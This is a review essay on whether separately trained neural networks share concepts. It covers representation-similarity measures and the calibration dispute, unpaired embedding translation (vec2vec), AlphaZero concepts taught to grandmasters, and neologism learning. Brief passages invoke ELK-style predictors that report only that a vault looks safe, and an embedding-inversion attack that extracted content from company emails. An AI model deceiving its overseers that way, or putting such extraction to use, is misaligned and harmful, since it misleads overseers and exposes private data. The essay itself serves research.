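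The theory still requires a demanding form of redundancy, since a perfect system exists only if the answer to any one question is enough to recover everything in the notebooks which that question shares with others. Demski adds that even nearly perfect systems are sometimes impossible. The theory also ignores how much computing the clerk has to do, and Demski finds the rule about fetching notebooks hard to justify except by its results.

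When two systems are further from perfect, the match between them may be looser. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, considers a random walk, in which somebody repeatedly steps left or right by chance. Two observers each divide the walk into shorter and shorter stretches and record the walker's position at each dividing point, but they choose different points. None of the first observer's variables exactly matches one of the second's, but a few of the second's together give a good estimate of any one of the first's. This is like using a short phrase to translate a word that has no equivalent in the other language.

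Kirchner has tried the scoring method on features from small language models, including GPT-2. For the opening words of children's stories, the best features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another network's activity with a few active features at a time. An older statistical method did better in another task, where the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. In that task, the sparse autoencoder used separate features for individual words, and each feature was inactive about 98% of the time. Kirchner has not yet tested Eisenstat's main claim, that two good systems agree on their concepts, but suggests doing so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing what they find.

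## Neural networks trained apart: whether they share concepts and can be translated

Researchers have compared separately trained networks for years, mostly by looking at whole embeddings rather than single features like those in Kirchner's test. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a network uses to represent a sentence or a picture. The seventh number in one network's list usually has nothing to do with the seventh in another's, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead. For example, if one network gives a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog similar embeddings, they check whether the other network does too.

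### Neighbours and distances

One common measure is neighbour overlap. For each input, a researcher lists the k other inputs with the closest embeddings in the first network, makes the same list for the second network, and counts how many inputs are on both lists:

neighbour overlap = average of (shared neighbours ÷ k) over all inputs

This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes account of the whole pattern of distances. The researcher first subtracts the average embedding from every embedding in a network. The similarity of inputs i and j is then the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If this is aᵢⱼ in the first network and bᵢⱼ in the second, then

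CKA = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ aᵢⱼ² × Σ bᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if one network's layout is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two tiny networks represent each of six words with a single number:

| | cat | dog | apple | pear | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
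| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In both networks, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog", of "apple" is "pear" and of "car" is "lorry". With k = 1, the neighbour overlap is therefore 1, the highest possible score. But network A puts the fruit between the animals and the vehicles, while network B puts the animals in the middle, so "cat" is 20 away from "car" in A and only 10 away in B. CKA for these networks is 0.25. Randomly shuffling the words of one network would give an average of 0.20 on both measures, so by CKA the networks hardly agree.

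### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent things more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and the other from text. They suggested this happens because both kinds of data come from the same world, and the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of it. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns networks that already exist, so people can test it directly.

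Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language network. For each picture, such as one of a lighthouse, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision network. They then checked how many of those neighbours' captions were also among the nearest neighbours of the lighthouse's caption in the language network. The overlap was greater for more capable language networks.

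Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* with 204 pairs of networks, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. Some of the vision models are CLIP models, which learned from pictures together with text, so not every pair had learned completely apart. Scores again rose with capability, but they identified two reasons why larger networks might score higher without having more in common.

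One reason is width, since longer embeddings leave more room for accidental resemblance. For unrelated embeddings of d numbers each, the CKA expected by chance from n inputs is roughly proportional to d/n, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in these experiments. The other reason is depth. Each layer has its own embedding of the input, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, and the best of 768 accidental scores will tend to be higher than the best of 100.

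Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that the lighthouse might get the caption of a tractor. They compare all the layers again, keep the highest score and repeat this with many different shuffles. They then set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculate

calibrated score = (observed score − t) ÷ (1 − t),

or zero if the observed score is below t. This changed how closely the scores followed the capability of the language model:

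| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | The whole pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The two layouts after lining them up as well as possible | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | The ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Calibration makes little difference to neighbour overlap because two unrelated networks, however wide, share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. In a further test, distances did not match across networks, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. They regard it as a refinement of the original, since two networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours.

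### The dispute over calibration

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they used a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The share of common links grew with capability even after calibration, and across the 204 pairs it correlated closely with neighbour overlap (0.968).

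They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, the global score fell to 35% of its original value and the local score to 39%. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell to about 6%. The scores also rose less with capability as the settings became stricter. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

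In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) doubt that the tree says much about the global layout. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those the networks shared. The six words show how this can make the overlap misleading. Each network's tree has five links, and three of them (cat–dog, apple–pear and car–lorry) are in both trees, so the overlap is 60%. But the trees share neither of the two links that join the three groups, and only those links show how the groups are arranged.

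Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest actual score. Suppose a small network has an observed score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.29. A larger network has an observed score of 0.60, but one of its layers varies in so many independent directions that the threshold rises to 0.50. Its calibrated score is 0.20, lower than the small network's, even though its observed score is higher.

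They checked this in four families of language models. The figures are correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the observed score. It barely changed the trend in Pythia, where the observed score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers or the last layers instead of searching for the best pair of layers, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families.

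So the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 is weak evidence against global convergence, but the reply doesn't establish it either. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into the expected order by chance one time in six. With another standard way of rescaling the embeddings, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the growth in neighbour overlap, which both sides accept, can depend on how the embeddings are rescaled.

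The amount of overlap is also small. Shi and colleagues found that with 256 pictures, a typical vision model and language model shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. With 16,384 pictures, they shared 0.85%, compared with 0.06% by chance. Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, took a similar fall as a sign that the networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the test becoming stricter. Among 256 pictures, the ten nearest to a terrier may be all sorts of animals, but among 16,384 they may all be terriers. The overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection.

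These explanations are compatible. A vision model and a language model may both separate animals from vehicles but differ in which terriers they represent as most alike. Copies of one small language model, trained from different random starting points, overlapped by nearly the same amount at every collection size, so networks of the same kind seem to share finer distinctions too.

The networks might also put all distances in the same order but on different scales. Shi and colleagues proved that two training methods can produce this result in a simplified model. In the real vision and language models, however, allowing for any change of scale that preserves the order explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than allowing for a change of units and zero point, so the models do differ in which things they represent as most similar.

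### Untrained networks

A high similarity score may not come from learning at all. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models. They also tested untrained versions of these models, whose adjustable numbers were still random:

| Average over pairs of models | Untrained | Trained |
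|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of the five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less similar. The models' width may have inflated the CKA scores, which Usama and Chang did not calibrate as Gröger and colleagues did. Width can't explain the neighbour scores, which would be below 1% by chance. The most likely explanation is that even a random network tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings. Two problems that share many words will then be close together in both untrained models, though neither model has learned anything about the problems.

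This is a good reason not to treat a high score between two language models as evidence of shared concepts. It matters less for comparisons between pictures and captions, because those inputs share no words that a random network could preserve. It also doesn't contradict the claim that similarity grows with capability among trained networks.

Other results from the same experiment count against a simple link between similarity and success. Embeddings were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on those most of the models got right (0.830), though in mathematics the reverse was true. The similarity also came mostly from the earlier stages of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer from which a simple program could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after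 it. The models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently.

### Translating without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same meanings in the same shape, we should be able to translate between them by fitting one shape onto the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that does this for text. It receives a million embeddings from each network, with the two sets made from different texts. It gets no matching pairs and no information about what the texts said. Unlike the method that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for whale codas, vec2vec depends on the two sides having nearly the same geometry.

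The program sends every embedding through a shared space. To translate an embedding x from network 1 to network 2, it calculates

translation = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

A₁ converts the embedding into a common format, T processes it in the same way whichever network it came from, and B₂ converts the result into network 2's format. The corresponding parts A₂ and B₁ handle translation in the other direction. Training adjusts all five parts to reduce four kinds of error, which engineers call losses:

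| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Translations that a second program can tell apart from genuine embeddings, with a similar test inside the shared space |
| Reconstruction | Changes to an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own network |
| Cycle consistency | Changes to an embedding after translation to the other network and back |
| Geometry | Changes in how similar two texts are to each other |

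The first three losses would allow some systematic mistakes, such as turning every text about cooking into one about football and vice versa. The results could look genuine, and translating them back would restore the originals. The geometry loss penalises this swap unless cooking and football have the same relations to each other and to everything else. In one test, removing any one of the geometry loss, the cycle loss or the adversarial test in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

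Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by translating an embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the other network came from the same text. Between five text networks, vec2vec was right 82% to 100% of the time. Three of these networks are built on the same earlier language model, BERT, and their embeddings matched each other's at least 99% of the time without translation. The 14 combinations of networks with different foundations are better evidence, because untranslated embeddings almost never matched there and vec2vec's accuracy still fell in the same range.

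It did less well on material unlike its training texts, which were questions and answers from Wikipedia:

| Test | Right matches, from worst to best combination |
|---|---|
| Texts like those in training | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| Texts translated to or from CLIP | 0% to 72% |

Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. In one test it was still 81% with 50,000 embeddings from one of the networks instead of a million, but it was 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. Someone with no matching pairs might not know which result was best. Other researchers later ran vec2vec on ten pairs of text networks. Averaged over all their results, 41% of the wrong candidates were closer to the translation than the right one was, compared with 50% for random matching.

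These failures seem to come from the training method, because a simpler program avoids most of them. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, sorts each network's embeddings into about 20 clusters of similar texts and uses the centre of each cluster as a landmark. The program then has to find out which landmark in one network corresponds to which in the other. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of landmarks i and j, it looks for the matching π that gives the largest value of

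Σ Sᵢⱼ(network 1) × Sπ(i)π(j)(network 2)

The program pairs landmarks across the two sets of embeddings when they have the same relations to the other landmarks in their own set. Because some matchings are wrong, it repeats the process 30 times with new clusters. It then describes every text by how close it is to each landmark, pairs texts across the two sets that have similar descriptions, and finds the rotation that best fits one set onto the other. Further rounds improve the fit.

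With 60,000 texts in total, Dar's program found the right match 96% to 100% of the time. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. With one pair of networks, occasional runs settled on a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy. Since little more than a rotation was enough, the embeddings of these text networks must have nearly the same shape.

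### Matching pictures to text

Matching pictures with text is a harder test. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (October 2026) matched the embeddings of seven vision models with those of three language models. They also matched clusters first and then looked for the best rotation, but they used a better method to match the clusters. They gave the program pictures and captions from the same collection, MS COCO, but never a picture together with its own caption.

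They measured the share of wrong captions that were closer to a picture than the right one. The average was 0.154, so among a thousand captions, about 154 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and vec2vec was generally close to 0.5, the score for random matching. A CLIP model trained on 400 million pictures paired with their texts scored 0.0006.

The translation is much too rough to find the right caption, but it preserves broad categories. When the researchers used it to sort pictures into ten classes by name, such as aeroplanes and frogs, it was right 47.4% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. It also worked, with an average error of 0.236, when the captions came from a different collection and described none of the pictures, so the program can't have found hidden pairs.

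A few real pairs helped a great deal. With up to 20 pictures matched to their captions, the error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method given the same pairs. The geometry gives a rough fit, which the pairs then correct.

CKA predicted fairly well which embeddings the program could match. In tests across seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, it accounted for 69% of the variation in success. But calculating CKA requires matching pairs, and Schnaus and colleagues say there is still no reliable way to tell from unpaired embeddings whether two networks are similar enough to match.

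In the six-word example, the two tiny networks without their labels contain the same six numbers, 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. A translator would find a perfect fit and might still translate "cat" as "apple" and "pear" as "dog". That translation would pass the adversarial, reconstruction, cycle and geometry tests without error, but a single known pair, "cat" with "cat", would reveal the mistake. Real networks have thousands of dimensions and far more irregular layouts, so a perfect fit between them is very unlikely to be accidental. A rough fit between two very different minds would be harder to judge.

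### What the translations show about shared concepts

Where translation succeeds, the geometry serves as the anchor, so nobody has to supply one. Ventris needed place names as well as his grid to decipher Linear B, but a network's layout of a million texts is apparently irregular enough to fit another network's layout in only one way. The experiments find working translations between particular networks, but they don't test the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents.

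Translating a network's embeddings reveals what they mean only if someone can interpret the embeddings they are translated into. Jha and colleagues extracted information from as many as 80% of a set of company emails, given only the emails' embeddings from an unknown network. They could do this because they had translated the embeddings into those of a network they could run on any sentence they liked. If both networks had been unknown to them, the translation would have turned one list of numbers they couldn't interpret into another.

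The networks also have much in common besides the world they describe. Most of the text networks have similar designs, and all of them learned from human writing, in which people have already sorted the world into cats, lorries and diseases. The photographs show what people chose to photograph, and the captions in MS COCO were written to describe them. Schnaus and colleagues point out that much of the text on the web doesn't describe visible scenes and may fit pictures less well. Agreement between such networks is therefore weak evidence that we would share concepts with a whale, an alien or an AI system that learned mainly from its own experience.

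Another of their results depends less on human categories. They matched two kinds of measurements of the same type of blood cells, one recording which genes were active and the other recording which stretches of DNA were open. Only 8.9% of wrong candidates were closer than the right one. Nobody had described the cells in words for either measurement, so the shared geometry presumably came from the cells themselves. This supports the idea that the world can give different kinds of data a common structure. But biologists designed both measurements to study cells, and a different kind of mind might not pay attention to the same features.

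### Whether similarity settles what a representation is about

Even a perfect match might not show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state of a brain or a network usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state could represent dogs, with the horse causing an error, or it could represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", with no error. Correlations between the state and the animals fit both descriptions. A second network with the same responses to dogs and horses would match the first on every measure of similarity, but the match would not show which description is right. Similarly, two predictors could agree perfectly about the diamond in the vault because both track only whether it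 looks safe on camera.

Landau and Keren object to the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that networks are discovering the structure of reality. They acknowledge a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. The measurements could support this reading without settling what any single state is about.

To settle that, many philosophers look at what a state is for. On some theories, a state represents dogs if evolution gave it the function of helping an animal respond to dogs. Neural networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also give a state a function, once the system has used the state successfully and received feedback from its surroundings. Researchers would then need to find out how the rest of a network uses a state, as well as what the state correlates with.

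Usama and Chang's experiment illustrates the difference. They trained a simple program on one model's activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. But when they removed the part of a model's activity that carried this information, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed. The models apparently shared some information that they hardly used, although an advantage of about three percentage points is weak evidence that they shared it.

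## Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

To translate a machine's concept, people need a matching concept of their own. If they don't have one, they could try to learn the machine's concept instead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could do this.

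AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its internal states correspond strongly to many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

### How the researchers found candidates

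AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and assume the network represents it as a direction in its activity. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

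To find a direction, the researchers compare the line AlphaZero prefers with lines it considered and rejected. They look for weights v that satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ, for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, with the values (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 1) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would separate them, with scores of 5 and 1. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, to leave out irrelevant information. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

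To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. This produced many directions, but two filters removed most of them because they applied to only one position or matched ideas that people already had.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collect positions in which the same direction separates good lines from bad ones. They choose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train the student on some of the positions and test it on the rest. For comparison, they also train it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which should help it less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

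The second filter tests whether the concept is missing from human games. The researchers fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which its activity varied in each set. They then tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from each set, using the same number of directions from both. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately, however many they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both.

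The second filter is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. It compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but avoid playing it because it looks unsound. It also describes human games only in terms of AlphaZero's own network.

### The trial with four grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title of some kind. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, which had no names or descriptions. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases.

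| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6%, which doesn't match the counts. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before instruction and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

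Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, since the counts imply at least 0.3. The researchers describe the trial as a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without instruction, or after studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect surprising answers. Schut and colleagues raise the latter possibility but suggest that such experienced players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. Even so, the first player's score of zero shows only that the player's moves differed from AlphaZero's, and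 they may still have been good. Learning what kind of answer the puzzles required could therefore have helped a great deal.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, which follows the usual advice to bring pieces into play and control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, and only then back to e3:

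| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | White's bishop goes to g5, and Black advances a pawn to h6 to challenge it |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats to the grandmaster's square, and Black castles |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | After exchanges in the centre, White's queen is on d4, where a black bishop can take it |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4 | White takes a knight, lets Black take the queen and then takes the bishop |

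By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop together worth six. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White is better. White would be losing if the pawn had not moved, so the sacrifice depends on the detour to g5.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and in one line later gives up a pawn next to the white king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the player explained that the queen move stops a black knight, protects a pawn and prepares the pawn sacrifice, which the player called "not natural". The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four puzzles.

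Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that the link between the two puzzles may not be clear. Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. The researchers wrote the description of the concept themselves, because their method produces a direction and a set of examples but no explanation.

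### A concept or a habit

The grandmasters may have learned a concept, or just a habit of choosing certain kinds of move. The final puzzles used new positions, so the players couldn't have memorised the answers, which is evidence that they learned a concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, adds that a correct move counted as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. Under this rule, a player who had only learned to guess AlphaZero's choices, rather like the human simulator in ELK with the roles reversed, would have lost points.

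The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. They could already see the idea but didn't trust it, so instruction may have worked partly by changing their confidence. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces than people do. A player who learned only to worry less about losing pieces might solve more puzzles across many concepts.

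The researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a player one concept and also testing the player on another. Equal improvement on both would suggest a general habit. The researchers did something similar with the student network, which improved on random positions as well as on the concept it had studied, so some of what it learned was general. The same may be true of the grandmasters.

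Another useful test would include positions where the plan looks right but fails. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used such near misses to test explanations by eight language models. Each model received four positions that followed a strong move and four that followed a weaker one, and had to state the difference. One explanation, that Black had a pawn on d6, fit the first four positions and not the other four, but it also fit near misses in which the advantage had disappeared.

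Each explanation's score was its lowest accuracy across new good positions, new bad positions and near misses. The models averaged 3% to 17%, and 17% to 30% when they first collected chess ideas and kept those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Fifteen titled players chose between the two kinds of explanation and preferred the second in 60% of cases, though with so few players the true figure could be below half.

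Every puzzle in the final phase of the grandmasters' trial was an example of a concept they had studied, so a player who had learned to try the concept's plan in every position would not have been penalised for it. The trial is reasonable evidence that the players could recognise some new uses of AlphaZero's ideas, but not that they knew when those ideas stop working.

### What made chess an easy case

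AlphaZero and the grandmasters already shared the board, the pieces and the rules, so any new concept had to be about things both could identify. The researchers could teach it by showing moves. The machine that tracks particles in a bag of apples doesn't have the objects a teacher would point to. Chess players can also try out a plan and see whether it works, whereas the owners of the vault may never find out that their diamond is gone.

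The filters made the task easier still, because they kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a small set of examples. The discarded 97.6% may include ideas that are useful to AlphaZero but too complicated to teach this way. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and the network may represent others differently.

A chess network may organise what it knows in ways unfamiliar to people, even though both play on the same board. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers might instead just drop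 information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

People can also learn from a machine without anyone looking inside it. *AI Finds A Way (2026)* cites evidence that human players of the board game Go improved, partly by abandoning traditional strategies, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016. They could study its games, but their improvement doesn't show whether they now group positions as AlphaGo does.

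### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a truly new concept may need a new word, but they used puzzles to avoid inventing one. Hewitt and colleagues, who also include Been Kim from the chess study, argue that people should coin such words. Chess players can discuss a game efficiently because they have words like "fork" and "pin", and they would need similar words to discuss AlphaZero's ideas. Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but they reply that nobody would want to describe a house every time they mentioned one.

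They also propose a way to teach a language model a new word. The model represents each word by an embedding, so they add an embedding for the new word and put the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then train the model until it is more likely to give the sample answers than other answers. Training adjusts only the new embedding, so the model responds as before when the word is absent.

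In one experiment, the researchers trained a new word to capture what Google's model Gemma rates as a good answer. Gemma scored its own answers out of five, and they trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards from this, because refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

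Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained seven words on a newer Gemma model and then asked it what they meant. A stronger model condensed its replies into a description. The researchers then put the description, or a synonym that Gemma had suggested, in place of the word. These are some of the results, as percentages of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples:

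| What the examples had in common | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This test shows whether a description has the right effect on the model, but not whether it gives people the right meaning. For wrong answers, the description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or refuse to engage. That fits useless answers better than false ones, yet the description scored higher than the word itself.

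In an informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on the models but makes little sense to people.

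Most of these words stand for ideas that people already have. One exception is a word for answers that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the word, and 28% when shown five examples instead. Somebody can use this word without knowing what the answers have in common, much as Richardson's English speakers can borrow "flurg" without directly understanding it. The grandmaster, by contrast, understood the queen move well enough to explain it.

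Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B:

| Request | Gap closed for short answers | Gap closed for answers suited to children |
|---|---|---|
| The new word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary instructions | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

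So a new word may be no better than a plain request when the idea is easy to put into English. The drop in the last row is more serious because people need to combine words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, and found that training on more varied requests helped.

Mistral also occasionally invented words, such as "Poornessily", when asked to explain the new word for child-friendly answers. Park and colleagues suspect that it was trying to write the new word, which it had seen only in questions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) addresses this by training a model on varied questions about a new word's meaning, so that it learns to write the word as well as read it.

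A model that can use a word in its own answers could give people more examples to learn from. But both Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues and Park and colleagues measured only how the models responded. To test whether people had learned a machine's concept, researchers would have to show them examples of answers that a new word describes, then ask them which answers it fits in an unfamiliar set that includes some near misses.
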